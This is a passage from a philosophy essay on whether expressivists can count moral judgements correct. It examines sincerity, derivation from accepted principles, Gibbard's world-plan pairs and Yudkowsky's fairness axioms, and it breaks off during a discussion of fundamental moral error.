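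Dreier, in another paper from 2004, suggested a test that doesn't depend on what anyone agreed to. In his example, which Suikkanen reports, a person can properly say "Open the door!" only if she is in a position to give the order and willing to do so. But it would be bizarre to reason "Open the door! Therefore, I have commanded something." If commanding were the truth condition of the first sentence, this argument would be valid. Similarly, "Eating meat is wrong; therefore, I have at least one moral attitude" is not valid, although anyone who sincerely says the first part does have a moral attitude. Ana's disapproval is a condition for properly asserting her sentence, which philosophers call an assertibility condition. Truth conditions have to explain which arguments are valid, and her disapproval doesn't do that.

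### Meat and grass

A more general defence starts from the fact that sincerity is a standard for all statements, not only moral ones. Schroeder (2010), in *Does expressivism have subjectivist consequences?*, uses the name "parity thesis" for the claim that a moral sentence is connected with an attitude in exactly the way that an ordinary sentence is connected with a belief. "Grass is green" expresses the belief that grass is green, and "I believe that grass is green" reports it. Nobody concludes that grass would change colour if people changed their minds. If Ana's sentence works in the same way, an expressivist has no more reason to think that eating meat would stop being wrong if Ana stopped disapproving of it.

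The thesis lets expressivists quickly test an argument against them by applying it to an ordinary factual sentence, such as "grass is green". If the conditions for using a sentence were its truth conditions, "grass is green" would be true whenever the speaker believed it, even if grass were not green.

Jackson and Pettit had anticipated the comparison, though, and thought it didn't help. Someone who says that snow is white expresses her belief by reporting its content, namely that snow is white. An attitude such as approval also has a content, since to approve of honesty is roughly to be in favour of people being honest. But if "Honesty is right" expressed approval by reporting that content, it would mean that people are honest, which is a different and less plausible claim.

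Schroeder agrees with them about this. In an earlier paper, *Expression for Expressivists* (2008), he looks for a relation between sentences and states of mind that would fit sentences about both meat and grass, and rejects the obvious candidates. One is that a sentence expresses the state of mind that causes someone to utter it. In that case Ana, being polite to her in-laws, would express no disapproval. Expressivists hold that sentences get their meaning from the states they express, so her sentence would lose its usual meaning whenever she was insincere, but it has to keep that meaning for her to lie with it.

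Another candidate is that moral sentences convey attitudes in the way that "but" conveys a contrast. This requires the sentence to have a meaning already, whereas the attitude was supposed to provide it. Gibbard's account is more elaborate. In his example, Caesar tells Cleopatra that pirates captured him in his youth, using words that conventionally express that belief. He intends her to accept that he believes it, and since she thinks he should know, she infers that it is true. Schroeder finds this roundabout. If conventions can carry information about what Caesar believes, it is puzzling that they couldn't carry information about pirates directly. It is surely easier to establish a word for sticks, by pointing at one, than a sentence for the speaker's belief that something is a stick.

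Sincerity is central to the account Schroeder recommends to expressivists. Every sentence has a rule specifying the state of mind a speaker must be in to assert it, and the sentence expresses that state. A person may assert "Grass is green" only if she believes that grass is green, and "Eating meat is wrong" only if she disapproves of eating meat. The rule exists whether or not anyone obeys it, so an insincere speaker's words keep their meaning. A speaker can also obey the rule and still be mistaken. In Schroeder's example, a person who says that John McCain is president because he believes it is wrong about politics but has used the words correctly.

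This account is probably the best case for treating the sincerity standard as a standard of correctness. Ana's polite remark breaks a rule that is part of the meaning of her words, and breaking such a rule is a fault in any assertion. But the account requires the expressivist to hold that even "grass is green" gets its meaning from a rule about the speaker's beliefs. Schroeder, who doesn't endorse the theory, calls this highly controversial.

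He also wonders whether "correct" is itself a normative word here. If it is, according to expressivism, calling Ana's remark correct expresses an attitude towards it and doesn't just state a fact. He can't decide whether this is an objection. Frege's distinction between a game and the theory of the game helps with part of the problem. It is a factual matter whether English speakers follow such a rule and whether Ana's remark complies with it, but whether she ought to comply is a separate question.

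### Everything I disapprove of

Even if "Eating meat is wrong" doesn't mean that Ana disapproves of it, she might have to accept that the acts she disapproves of are exactly the acts that are wrong. Suikkanen thinks that expressivism commits everyone to accepting this about their own disapproval. Ana would reason: "Eating meat is wrong if and only if I can now correctly state that it is wrong. I can correctly state this if and only if I can sincerely state it. I can sincerely state it if and only if I disapprove of eating meat. Therefore eating meat is wrong if and only if I disapprove of it." She could repeat the argument for every other act.

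Suikkanen finds the conclusion objectionable even though it doesn't include the claim that Ana's disapproval makes things wrong. It would be quite a coincidence if her attitudes matched the moral truth in every case, and if they did, her disapproval would be the best evidence that an act was wrong.

An expressivist will want to reject the claim that a moral statement is correct whenever it is sincere. Suikkanen considers a racist who sincerely says that it is wrong to give ethnic minorities equal rights. Most people would call this statement incorrect despite its sincerity, but Suikkanen asks what the expressivist could mean by "incorrect". If she means that the statement is immoral, that isn't a fault in it as a statement, since telling a murderer where one's friend is hiding would be immoral even if the words were accurate. If she means that the statement fails to match the moral facts,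 she has given up expressivism. And if, as a minimalist, she calls it false to express her support for equal rights, Suikkanen replies that the expressivist's attitudes explain why she thinks the racist is incorrect but not why he is incorrect.

Schroeder replies that the argument uses "correct" in two senses. If it means "true", then the claim that Ana's statement is correct whenever it is sincere is false, as it would be for a non-moral statement. If it means "assertible", that claim is acceptable, but the first step, that eating meat is wrong if and only if Ana can correctly say so, may not be true, even though she can't sensibly deny it. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. "George W. Bush is in Texas, but I don't believe that he is" is absurd to say, but it could be true, since Bush may be in Texas while the speaker believes he is in Maine. On the expressivist's view, to disapprove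 of eating meat is to think that it is wrong, so "Eating meat is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" is also absurd to say but could be true.

The general conclusion about everything Ana disapproves of also fails. No sane person believes that Texas contains all and only the things she thinks it contains. She knows that there are things in Texas she has never heard of, and that she has probably made a mistake somewhere. She can't identify the mistake, because if she could, she would correct it. Ana can take the same view of her moral opinions.

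This reply to the charge of subjectivism seems successful, but Suikkanen had anticipated part of it and raised a further problem. My belief about the colour of grass would be false now if the grass were a different colour from what I believe, but the expressivist hasn't explained what it would be for eating meat not to be wrong while Ana disapproves of it. As a minimalist, the expressivist can say that eating meat would then be permissible, which is true but uses another moral term. The parity thesis shows that a sincere moral statement may be false, but it doesn't give a factual account of what its falsehood would consist in.

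### Speakers who ask only for sincerity

Huw Price's *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003) distinguishes three norms by which people criticise assertions. A speaker can be at fault for saying what she doesn't believe, for believing it without adequate grounds, or for saying something that isn't true. Price imagines a community that lacks the norm of truth. Its members expect one another to be sincere and to have grounds, but when two of them disagree, they don't assume that either has made a mistake. One can drop the demand for grounds too, to see what moral discussion would be like if sincerity were the only standard.

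Suppose Ana and Ben belong to this simplified community. Ana says that eating meat is wrong, and Ben says it isn't. Each asks whether the other means it or is only trying to please someone, and each confirms that they mean it. They therefore agree that both have spoken correctly, even though they disagree about eating meat.

If sincerity is enough to make a moral judgement correct, Ana and Ben have no reason to continue arguing. If Ana describes a slaughterhouse, Ben can treat her description as interesting background to her opinion. If the same standard applied to the weather, and she said it was raining while he said it was dry, neither would need to look outside to check.

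If the standard again requires adequate grounds, Ana can ask Ben why he thinks eating meat is all right. He says that the farm he buys from treats its animals well, and he has visited it. She has read about several farms that don't. Each may have adequate grounds, given what they know, and then both judgements will again count as correct.

The norm of truth changes this. It implies that if eating meat is wrong, Ben is incorrect to say that it isn't, however sincere and well informed he is. Ana thinks eating meat is wrong, so she and Ben each have to find fault with what the other says. Price thinks this gives people a general reason to argue and so to find out what others know. In *Global Expressivism and Alethic Pluralism*, he says that truth doesn't have to be a substantial property for this to work, and that we need to explain why ordinary speakers have the concept. An expressivist can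 accept his explanation, which is that the norm is useful to a community.

Price thinks people use "true" and "false" to express approval and disapproval of what others assert. *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) finds his question useful but answers it differently, arguing that people use the words to acknowledge or reject a speaker's authority. On either view, when Ana calls Ben's statement false, she does something she doesn't do when she calls it insincere, and she can do it while granting that he is sincere.

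Some arguments may be closer to the exchange over the mustard than Price allows. Crispin Wright thinks that when one person finds sushi delicious and another finds it disgusting, each can call the other's opinion false merely to record disagreement, without suggesting that the other is at fault. Price disagrees with Wright even about such cases. But even if Wright is right about sushi, Ana would find it hard to think of meat in this way. If Gibbard is right about what her judgement involves, she plans to resent Ben for eating the steak, and it would be odd to do this while finding nothing wrong with his opinion that eating it is permissible.

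Jackson and Pettit also argue that expressivists explain moral disagreement no better than subjectivists do, because both can say that it consists in a difference of attitude. They point out that a person's disagreement with Hitler's moral outlook didn't begin when she first mentioned it. Schroeder answers that it is harder to explain how Ana can disagree with Ben by saying that what he says is false. A subjectivist has to tell her that it is true, since Ben has the attitude he reports. An expressivist can let her call it false, on a minimalist understanding of the word. But an expressivist who recognised no standard except sincerity would lose this advantage, because she too would have to tell Ana that Ben is correct.

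Knowing that Ana is sincere is still useful to Ben. It assures him that her words are a reliable guide to her attitudes, so he can predict that she will mind if he brings sausages to her birthday party, and that appealing to her principles will be worthwhile. But sincerity concerns a speaker's relation to her own words, and two people can sincerely contradict each other. They can also both be insincere. If Ana were humouring her in-laws while Ben, who secretly feels terrible about the steak, was showing off to his friends, the standard would count both as incorrect, although eating meat must be either wrong or not wrong. If only Ben were bluffing, his confession would remove his objection without showing that Ana was right about meat. To decide that, she would have to apply the norm of truth to what he said, and she can't do so without first deciding whether eating meat is wrong.

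## Counting a moral judgement correct when it follows from accepted principles

Ana already accepts some general moral principles, and she can use them to judge whether it is wrong for Ben to eat his steak. So perhaps a moral judgement is correct when it follows from the principles the judge accepts, together with the non-moral facts. Under this rule, Ana's judgement can be sincere and still incorrect, because people often misjudge what their own principles imply.

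The mathematical model for this standard comes in two versions.

### Moves and consequences

Game formalism compares mathematics to chess and holds that its symbols stand for nothing. Frege attributed it to the German mathematicians Heine and Thomae and attacked it in 1903. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on formalism, Frege was attacking a straw man. Thomae had said only that signs have no further content inside the calculating game, and he accepted that number words could name things outside it.

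An if-thenist thinks that mathematical sentences state what follows from what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductivism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* gives the example of "2 is prime", which on this view means that the sentence "2 is prime" follows deductively from the axioms of arithmetic. Bertrand Russell opened *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903) by defining pure mathematics as the class of all propositions of the form "p implies q", with some restrictions on p and q. The if-thenist allows only logical steps, and whether a sentence follows from given axioms is an objective matter, whatever one thinks of the axioms.

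An expressivist can't accept all of if-thenism, because a moral sentence that stated what follows from Ana's principles would only report a fact about her. But the expressivist can count Ana's verdict correct when it follows from her principles, without treating the verdict as a statement about what follows from them.

The expressivist also avoids a regress that threatens the if-thenist, who reads mathematical claims as claims about what follows from axioms. Those claims look mathematical too, so a consistent if-thenist would seem to have to reinterpret them as claims about what follows from further axioms, and so on for ever. To stop the regress, the if-thenist has to accept facts about what follows without reinterpreting them. The expressivist can accept these facts without changing her view, since she denies only moral facts.

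### Ana's derivation

Ayer's remark about casuistry and Hare's account of reasoned decisions already contain parts of the moral version. Combining them into a factual standard of correctness for expressivists is a reconstruction, and so is the following example.

1. Causing suffering merely for pleasure is wrong.
2. Eating this steak causes suffering merely for pleasure.
3. Therefore, eating this steak is wrong.

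Suppose the steak turns out to be made of mushrooms. Ana's verdict follows from her principle and her beliefs, but the standard requires it to follow from her principle and the facts. It doesn't, so the verdict is incorrect, and the waiter can correct it without having any view about meat.

Ana can also reason badly. She learns that her neighbour's hens don't suffer and concludes that there is nothing wrong with eating their eggs. This doesn't follow from her principle that causing suffering for pleasure is wrong, which leaves open whether anything else is wrong. She would need another principle, perhaps that an act is wrong only if it harms someone. People rarely state such principles, although most of their judgements that something is all right seem to depend on them.

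If Ana has no such principle, neither "Eating the eggs is wrong" nor "Eating the eggs is not wrong" follows from what she accepts. If-thenists have the same problem with sentences that the axioms don't settle. They have to count both the sentence and its negation as false, although mathematicians generally assume that every precise statement of arithmetic is either true or false, even if no one can prove it. It would be odd to call both verdicts incorrect in Ana's case, so it is better to sort verdicts into those her principles support, those they exclude and those they leave open.

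Few people could list their principles. Babylonian mathematicians didn't state theirs either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests treating whatever they would accept without argument as an axiom. That is too permissive for Ana's case, because she may accept without argument that eating this particular lamb is wrong. If that counts as a principle, her verdict follows from itself, and no firmly held verdict could fail the standard. The standard therefore has to be limited to general principles, and finding out which ones Ana holds requires looking at more than the verdict being tested.

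### Whether an attitude can follow from anything

Logicians usually call an argument valid when its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. But expressivists hold that the first and last lines of Ana's argument express attitudes, and it isn't obvious that one attitude can follow from another.

Geach's objection to theories like Hare's turns on this difficulty. Since he relied on an observation of Frege's, philosophers call it the Frege–Geach problem. Frege had noticed that a sentence can keep its meaning whether or not the speaker is asserting it. Someone who says "If it is snowing, the children will want to play outside" isn't asserting that it is snowing, but "it is snowing" means what it always means. Now take Geach's argument:

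1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. Therefore, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

This argument looks valid. But if "lying is wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, it seems to mean one thing in the first line and another in the second. The argument would then fail in the same way as "Ben is at the bank; if he is at the bank, his feet are wet; so his feet are wet", where the first "bank" is a place to deposit a cheque and the second is the side of a river.

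A minimalist about truth can say that the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false. But as Faraci (2017) notes in *On Leaving Room for Doubt*, most philosophers agree that truth and propositions in the minimalist's sense can't explain why moral sentences conflict. The expressivist still has to show that the attitudes are related in the right way.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare suggested that the meaning of a sentence lies in the act it is suited to perform. "Lying is wrong" is suited to condemning lying even when nobody is using it to do that, so its meaning stays constant. Hare would still have needed a logic for combining such acts, which he didn't work out.

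Blackburn proposed in 1984 that the conditional expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. Accepting it commits a person to disapproving of getting his brother to lie if he disapproves of lying. Someone who has this commitment and disapproves of lying, but doesn't mind getting his brother to lie, has what Blackburn called a "fractured sensibility". This seems to be a fault, but a man who despises hypocrites and is one himself also has a fractured sensibility, and he may not have made a mistake in logic. Ana's derivation is valid only if it is a mistake in logic to accept its premises and reject its conclusion.

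### Three places for "not"

Even without conditionals, the problem arises with the word "not", which can go in three places in the sentence "Ben thinks that eating meat is wrong".

| What is said of Ben | In terms of disapproval |
|---|---|
| He does not think that eating meat is wrong | He does not disapprove of eating meat |
| He thinks that not eating meat is wrong | He disapproves of not eating meat |
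| He thinks that eating meat is not wrong | ? |

The three rows describe different conditions. A baby fits the top row, since it has no views about meat. An enthusiast who thinks everyone has a duty to support cattle farmers fits the middle row. Ben fits the bottom row, where the translation fails because "Ben thinks that eating meat is wrong" has three places for "not" (beside "thinks", "eating" and "wrong"), while "Ben disapproves of eating meat" has only two. Translating the bottom row as approval doesn't work either, because Ben may think that eating meat is not wrong without thinking it good.

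An expressivist could introduce another attitude and say that Ben tolerates eating meat. Schroeder objects that this assumes disapproval and tolerance are inconsistent without explaining why. When a person believes both that it is raining and that it isn't, they hold one attitude, belief, toward two incompatible contents. Disapproval and tolerance are two different attitudes toward the same content, so their inconsistency needs another explanation.

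Pérez Carballo, in *Negation, expressivism, and intentionality*, thinks one could resist Schroeder's demand. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea seems to have inconsistent preferences, although what she prefers in one case doesn't contradict what she prefers in another. Perhaps disapproval and tolerance are inconsistent in a similar way. But he is willing to grant the demand, because he thinks Gibbard's theory can meet it.

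### Gibbard's pairs

Gibbard describes a person's whole outlook, factual and practical, by what it rules out. A possible world is a complete way things could be, so it settles every factual question. In his 1990 book, Gibbard paired each world with a complete norm, which classifies every possible act in every situation as required, forbidden or merely permitted. By 2003 he was using complete plans, which he called hyperplans and which sort acts into only two classes. Nobody has a complete plan or a complete view of the facts, so Ana has ruled out some of the pairs and left others open.

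A small example shows how this works. Suppose the only factual question is whether the cow suffered, and the only acts are eating the steak and getting Ben to eat it. There are two possible worlds. There are four complete plans, since each act may be ruled out or allowed, and so there are eight pairs. Ana now accepts three sentences:

1. If the cow suffered, eating the steak is wrong.
2. The cow suffered.
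3. If eating the steak is wrong, getting Ben to eat it is wrong.

The table gives the number of the sentence that eliminates each pair when she takes them in order.

| | Both acts ruled out | Only eating ruled out | Only getting Ben to eat ruled out | Both acts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow suffered | open | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cow did not suffer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

One pair is left, and its plan rules out getting Ben to eat the steak. So "Getting Ben to eat it is wrong" follows from what Ana accepts. If she also accepts that getting Ben to eat it is not wrong, she rejects the last pair too. On Gibbard's account, being inconsistent means having rejected every combination of facts and plans.

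Conditionals are no longer a problem, because someone who accepts only the third sentence leaves open six pairs, including some in which eating the steak is allowed, and so needn't disapprove of eating it. This approach can also represent the missing "not". If Ben has no opinion about eating the steak, he leaves open some plans that allow it and some that don't. If he thinks eating it is not wrong, he has eliminated every plan that rules it out. If he thinks not eating it is wrong, he has eliminated every plan that allows him not to eat it.

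Gibbard may have only represented the fact that a person can't accept both a sentence and its negation, without explaining it. Dreier suspects that people recognise a conflict here because they already think of moral sentences as expressing ordinary propositions, and that an expressivist isn't entitled to rely on this. Pérez Carballo replies that realists are no better off. They assume that it is inconsistent to believe incompatible things, but incompatible contents don't produce a conflict by themselves. A person can reasonably think it somewhat likely that it will rain and somewhat likely that it won't. Whether there is a conflict also depends on the kind of attitude she takes to those contents, so the realist has to say what is special about belief.

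The expressivist can say something similar about planning. People make plans to settle what to do, and someone who has rejected every plan that allows an act and every plan that rules it out has not settled whether to do it. This doesn't quite answer Dreier, since it appeals to the purpose of plans rather than to logic. But it makes the conflict between such states of mind much less mysterious than a conflict between disapproval and indifference.

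Faraci raises a different worry, about people who doubt whether anything is right or wrong. A nihilist, as he defines the term, thinks that every claim that would direct people's actions is false. She will say that eating meat is not wrong, without meaning to permit it. With Gibbard's pairs, however, she can accept "Eating meat is not wrong" only by rejecting every plan that rules it out, which is a practical decision in favour of allowing it. Faraci argues that popular expressivist solutions to the negation problem all have difficulty making sense of the nihilist's doubt. Hare was content to call such doubt incoherent, which seems hard to accept because even teenagers have it.

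The proposed standard is factual only if it is also a plain fact about Ana that she thinks eating meat is wrong. Gibbard's original account didn't guarantee this, because it made the truth of "Ana thinks that eating meat is wrong" depend partly on the norm in the world-norm pair used to evaluate it, as if Ana's psychology varied with what is permissible. Pérez Carballo describes a simple repair, on which the sentence is true in a given world if eating meat is wrong according to every pair that Ana leaves open in that world. The evaluator's own norm then makes no difference to the truth of that sentence, or of the claim that Ana's verdict follows from her principles and the facts. A vegetarian and a butcher who knew enough about Ana would therefore have to agree about that claim.

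### What follows from a contradiction

Suppose Ana accepts that eating meat is always wrong and that keeping a promise is never wrong. She then promises her grandmother to eat whatever is for dinner, and dinner is lamb stew. It now follows from her principles that eating the stew is wrong and that it isn't.

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If Ana's principles imply both that eating the stew is wrong and that it is not, she can infer from the first that either eating the stew or whistling is wrong. She can then use the second to conclude that whistling is wrong. She could prove in the same way that whistling is not wrong, and that murder is not wrong. In Gibbard's terms, she has no open pairs left, so every verdict trivially holds in all of them.

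Most people's principles probably conflict somewhere, and the standard would then count every verdict they could make as correct, because anything follows from a contradiction. Mathematicians would throw out an inconsistent set of axioms, but Ana can't very well suspend all moral judgement until she has sorted out her principles. She could use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, or count a verdict as correct only if it follows from every largest consistent selection of her principles. Either would stop a condemnation of whistling from counting as correct, but she still wouldn't know what to do about the stew, because logic doesn't favour one of the two principles over the other.

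The example also shows that whether principles are consistent can depend on the facts as well as on the principles themselves. Ana's two principles are compatible in a world where nobody promises to eat meat. Whether they conflict in her case depends on facts such as what her grandmother is cooking.

### Opposite verdicts from consistent principles

Now suppose that Ben accepts no principle about animal suffering. He thinks people may eat whatever they like unless it harms another person. Given the facts, it follows that eating the steak is not wrong. Ana's verdict follows from her principles and Ben's follows from his. Each set of principles is consistent, so both verdicts are correct by this standard.

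The same sum can have different answers in school arithmetic and arithmetic modulo 4, and this worries no one, because people doing sums in different systems aren't arguing. The logician Haskell Curry concluded that, in principle, "all formal systems stand on a par", and that what matters in mathematics is formal structure as such. But Ana and Ben are arguing about how people should treat animals. Their plans are incompatible, and hearing that they are working in different systems won't satisfy either of them.

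The geometer Moritz Pasch thought the axioms of geometry needed a basis in experience as well as consistency, and that a consistent system without that basis was merely "hypothetical geometry". A realist might hope for a comparable basis for moral axioms. An expressivist can't appeal to a moral reality that supports Ana's axioms but not Ben's. She can ask whether either set could be improved, but that would be a different standard.

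Still, this standard gives Ana and Ben more to discuss than sincerity did. Ben thinks it is wrong to kick dogs for fun. His principle about harming people may not imply this, and if he adds a principle that covers dogs, it may also cover cows. Ana can point this out without assuming anything that Ben rejects. But she can't make him accept a principle that rules out eating steak, because he could stay consistent by deciding that kicking dogs is all right.

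### Mere formalities

Even if Ana's verdict follows from her principles, she might wonder why that matters. A verdict about where to put the fork follows from the rules of etiquette, and plenty of people don't care about it. *Mere formalities* (Wodak 2018) discusses standards like these, which can determine what is correct without seeming to have any real authority. Philippa Foot pointed out that behaviour can offend against etiquette, as well as morality, even if the person doesn't care about either. Yet people readily accept that etiquette requires them to put the fork in a certain place and still ask whether they really have to.

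Sceptics about authority think this question has no clear meaning. Etiquette and morality each have their own "ought", and Foot said she had never met anyone who could explain an "ought" that belonged to no standard. According to Derek Baker, even if such an "ought" existed and told people to follow morality when the two conflict, it would only add another "ought" to the conflict, and one could ask why anybody should obey it.

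Wodak finds scepticism hard to accept because of cases like that of Kevin, a pimp who was fond of a woman but beat her because the rules of his trade required it. Kevin knew this was immoral. If no standard has authority over any other, beating her broke the rules of morality, not beating her would have broken the rules of pimping, and there is no further fact about which rules he should have followed. Wodak thinks Kevin must also have made a mistake by following the wrong rules.

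Wodak's explanation starts with pretend requirements. Some children in a wood pretend that tree stumps are bears and that they must capture them by tying ropes around them. They will say that they have to capture the bears, and also that they don't really have to. Wodak suggests that some people treat etiquette in the same way. They accept that the fork must go on the left, and act on it, without believing it. If the reasons etiquette provides are fictional, they can't outweigh real ones when someone is deciding what to do, just as a drawing of a one-ton turkey is no use to a host who needs a heavy turkey for dinner. This explains how one standard could have authority over another, but Wodak doesn't claim to have shown that morality has such authority.

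People can accept a principle without believing it, which creates a difficulty for a standard based on "accepted principles". The children accept that they must capture the bears, and it follows that they must capture the one by the path. That verdict is correct by their rules, but nobody would call it a correct moral judgement. So the principles must be ones the person judging is committed to. An expressivist can distinguish Ana's principle from a rule about forks because she plans to feel guilt if she breaks it and resentment if others do. Unlike the children, she also doesn't give up her principle when a game ends.

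But then the standard matters because Ana is committed to the principle, and logic only links the principle to the verdict. If she gives up the principle, the derivation doesn't require her to keep accepting the verdict. Kevin's case is harder because he seems to have been committed both to his trade's rules and to morality. The beating followed from his trade's rules, and its wrongness followed from morality. An expressivist can say he followed the wrong rules, but she is then making a moral judgement of her own.

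Someone might also ask why moral judgements should be consistent at all. For Hare, the meaning of "wrong" requires people to judge like acts alike. In *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, Elstein (2013) defends Hare but takes seriously what he calls the shmoralising objection. If the requirement comes only from moral concepts, a person could replace them with "shmoral" concepts that are similar but lack it. Elstein replies, following Kant, that the requirement comes from being an agent, and nobody who acts can opt out of that. He also thinks that the requirement eventually leads to utilitarianism. If he is right, Ben could not keep his principle just by applying it consistently.

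### Yudkowsky's axioms

In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) reaches a similar standard from a different starting point. In his example, three people find a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment. Yancy thinks a third each is fair, Zaire wants the whole pie, and Xannon thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everyone's ideas about fairness. Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. He thinks "fair" refers to a logical function, a rule that gives the fair division for a situation, and that in this case it gives each person a third.

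Yudkowsky lists three possible sources of disagreement about fairness. Somebody may have reasoned badly, for instance by dividing by three incorrectly. Somebody may have the facts wrong, for instance by thinking there are two pies. Or people may be using the word "fair" for different functions. Ana made the first two errors with the eggs and the mushroom steak. In the third case, Yudkowsky says, people want different things rather than disagreeing about a common subject.

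Yudkowsky thinks the axioms in this theory specify what the conversation is about, as the axioms of arithmetic specify that it is about numbers. He doesn't regard them as assumptions that still need a justification. A machine that cares only about making paperclips wouldn't be mistaken about what is right, because it wouldn't be thinking about rightness.

This makes Yudkowsky a cognitivist, someone who thinks that moral judgements are beliefs and can be true or false. When Yancy says that a third each is fair, he states that the function gives this result, and his statement is true because it does. He may also feel strongly about it, but the feeling doesn't give his sentence its meaning. On an expressivist's version of the standard, "fair" expresses Yancy's commitment to dividing things equally, and only the further claim that his verdict follows from this commitment is true as a matter of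 logic. In a comment on *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky calls himself a moral cognitivist and says he finds that label less ambiguous than "realist". LessWrong's *Metaethics* loosely classes him as a cognitivist but not a realist, and compares his view with that of Frank Jackson, who with Pettit tried to turn expressivism into subjectivism. Yudkowsky denies that it is anti-realism to say that logic makes moral statements true.

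Yudkowsky also denies that his view is relativism. Under the reconstructed standard, Ana's verdict would lose its support if she dropped her principle about suffering. In Yudkowsky's view, by contrast, what is right wouldn't change even if every human being came to want something else. He accepts that people save babies partly because human beings find certain reasons compelling, but he holds that saving them is right because children should live and be happy, which isn't a fact about human psychology.

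It is hard to say when two people are using the same axioms. Yudkowsky grants that people have no conscious access to their moral premises and must infer them partly from their conclusions. He imagines aliens who eat babies, and holds that they don't disagree with humans about morality, because it is a mistake to translate the aliens' word as "morality". Another commenter replied that the same reasoning would lead to the absurd conclusion that the Spanish word *ética* doesn't mean "ethics" if Spaniards and English speakers have different moral priorities.

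The same question arises for Ana and Ben, who may have different basic principles. If they do, then on Yudkowsky's account they mean different things by "wrong" and can both be right. An expressivist can say that they still disagree, because in Gibbard's terms each has ruled out every plan that the other leaves open. Similarly, Zaire and Yancy disagree because they have incompatible plans for the same pie, whatever each of them means by "fair".

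## Counting a moral judgement correct when it would survive improvement

Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. When this Caligula judges that he ought to have a prisoner tortured, his judgement is sincere and follows from his principles and the facts. It is therefore correct by both the sincerity standard and the standard of following from accepted principles. It would also be correct by any other standard that compares a judgement only with the judge's present commitments.

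Ana's case poses a less dramatic problem for such standards. She thinks eating meat is wrong, but she remembers being certain at nineteen of things that now embarrass her, so she supposes she could be wrong about meat too. The principles standard can make sense of her worry if she fears that she has the facts about cows wrong or has reasoned badly from her principle about suffering. But it takes that principle for granted, so it can't explain her worry if she is wondering whether the principle itself is mistaken.

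One remedy is to compare a person's moral judgement with the commitments she would have if she improved them. But calling a change an improvement looks like a moral judgement itself, as with Stevenson's sympathetic man and cold man. Expressivists have developed the idea anyway, mainly to explain how people can doubt their own moral views.

### Disapproving, but possibly mistaken

Doubt about a belief is easier to understand than doubt about an attitude. Bex-Priestley points out in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (2018) that someone who believes the cat is on the mat when it isn't has made a mistake, whereas someone who wants the cat to be on the mat when it isn't is merely unsatisfied. A person who says "I think grass is green, but I might be mistaken" believes that her belief may not represent the grass accurately. If she says "I think stealing is wrong, but I might be mistaken",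 then according to expressivists she disapproves of stealing and believes that there is something her disapproval may not do, but it is hard to say what that is.

Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, divides the problem into two challenges. The correctness challenge is to explain how moral judgements can be correct or incorrect if their function isn't to represent anything. Ana can start to meet it by calling people correct when they agree with her and incorrect when they don't. But then she can't make sense of the possibility that she, or anyone who agrees with her, is wrong. The fallibility challenge is to explain that possibility.

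Minimalism about truth doesn't help Ana understand how she could be mistaken. Gamester points out that if she calls it a fact that eating meat is wrong, she has only restated her view in new words, and she still has no way of understanding the possibility that it isn't a fact. She can use such words to describe her own fallibility only if she already understands it in some other way.

An expressivist could instead dismiss the correctness challenge. If "It is correct to believe that eating meat is wrong" just means "Eating meat is wrong", then asking what makes the belief correct is asking what makes eating meat wrong. That is a question for ethics, and a theory of moral language needn't answer it. Gamester objects that this is circular, because the puzzle was how an attitude could be correct, and on this view every answer expresses another attitude. The expressivist would also have to explain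 what state of mind Ana is in when she thinks she might be mistaken.

Blackburn takes roughly this line. He explains what it is to worry that one is in error, but admits that he says little about what moral error itself is. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, also concentrates on the worry. He argues that "I might be mistaken" expresses moral uncertainty, which the expressivist then has to explain. Gamester thinks his own theory is compatible with Beddor's, because he is trying to say what correctness is without appealing to moral facts. To show that this is possible, he offers a deliberately silly definition, on which a judgement is correct if and only if I agree with it. An expressivist is entitled to that definition, but nobody who used it could ever be mistaken.

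### Rebuilding the boat at sea

Blackburn gives his account of doubt in a short passage of *Ruling Passions* (1998). He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that he is an exception. So when he fears that one of his opinions is mistaken, he fears that it results from a defect of this kind and might not survive if he corrected that defect.

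To find out, he says, he stands on one part of the boat and inspects the others. The image comes from Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. Ana can examine her principle about suffering while relying on her admiration for coherence. Later, she can ask whether coherence deserves so much admiration while relying on something else she values. She never has to judge from a standpoint outside all her values, which suits an expressivist, who thinks there is no such standpoint for moral judgement.

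It is less clear where the rebuilding stops. Bex-Priestley imagines a great hall of hypothetical observers, arranged by how informed and how sensitive they are. He has modest scores and thinks it was wrong to invade Iraq in 2003. He admires Irene, whose scores are far higher, so when he doubts his view he is allowing that Irene may disagree with it. But Irene may not think she is perfect, and if she would rather be like Jon, Bex-Priestley should take Jon's opinion seriously too. The series may end with Edna, who is happy as she is, or go on for ever, or lead from Jon to Karen and back to Irene. Even an endless series can settle whether the invasion was wrong, if every observer from some point on agrees.

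There may also be more than one Edna. Many possible people would change nothing about themselves, and some of them, such as the ideally coherent Caligula, are horrible.

### A guarantee that only Ana has

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan accepts that Blackburn's proposal explains many of our worries about moral error, but argues that it fails when the error is fundamental.

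Egan calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, notices that this is ambiguous when there are several changes in a row, because the believer's standards may change along the way. She might assess the whole series by her initial standards or her final ones, or she might assess each change by the standards she has when she makes it. Ridge recommends the last reading, since the believer has no rational way of giving up a belief that is stable in this sense.

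Applied to Ana, the argument goes as follows.

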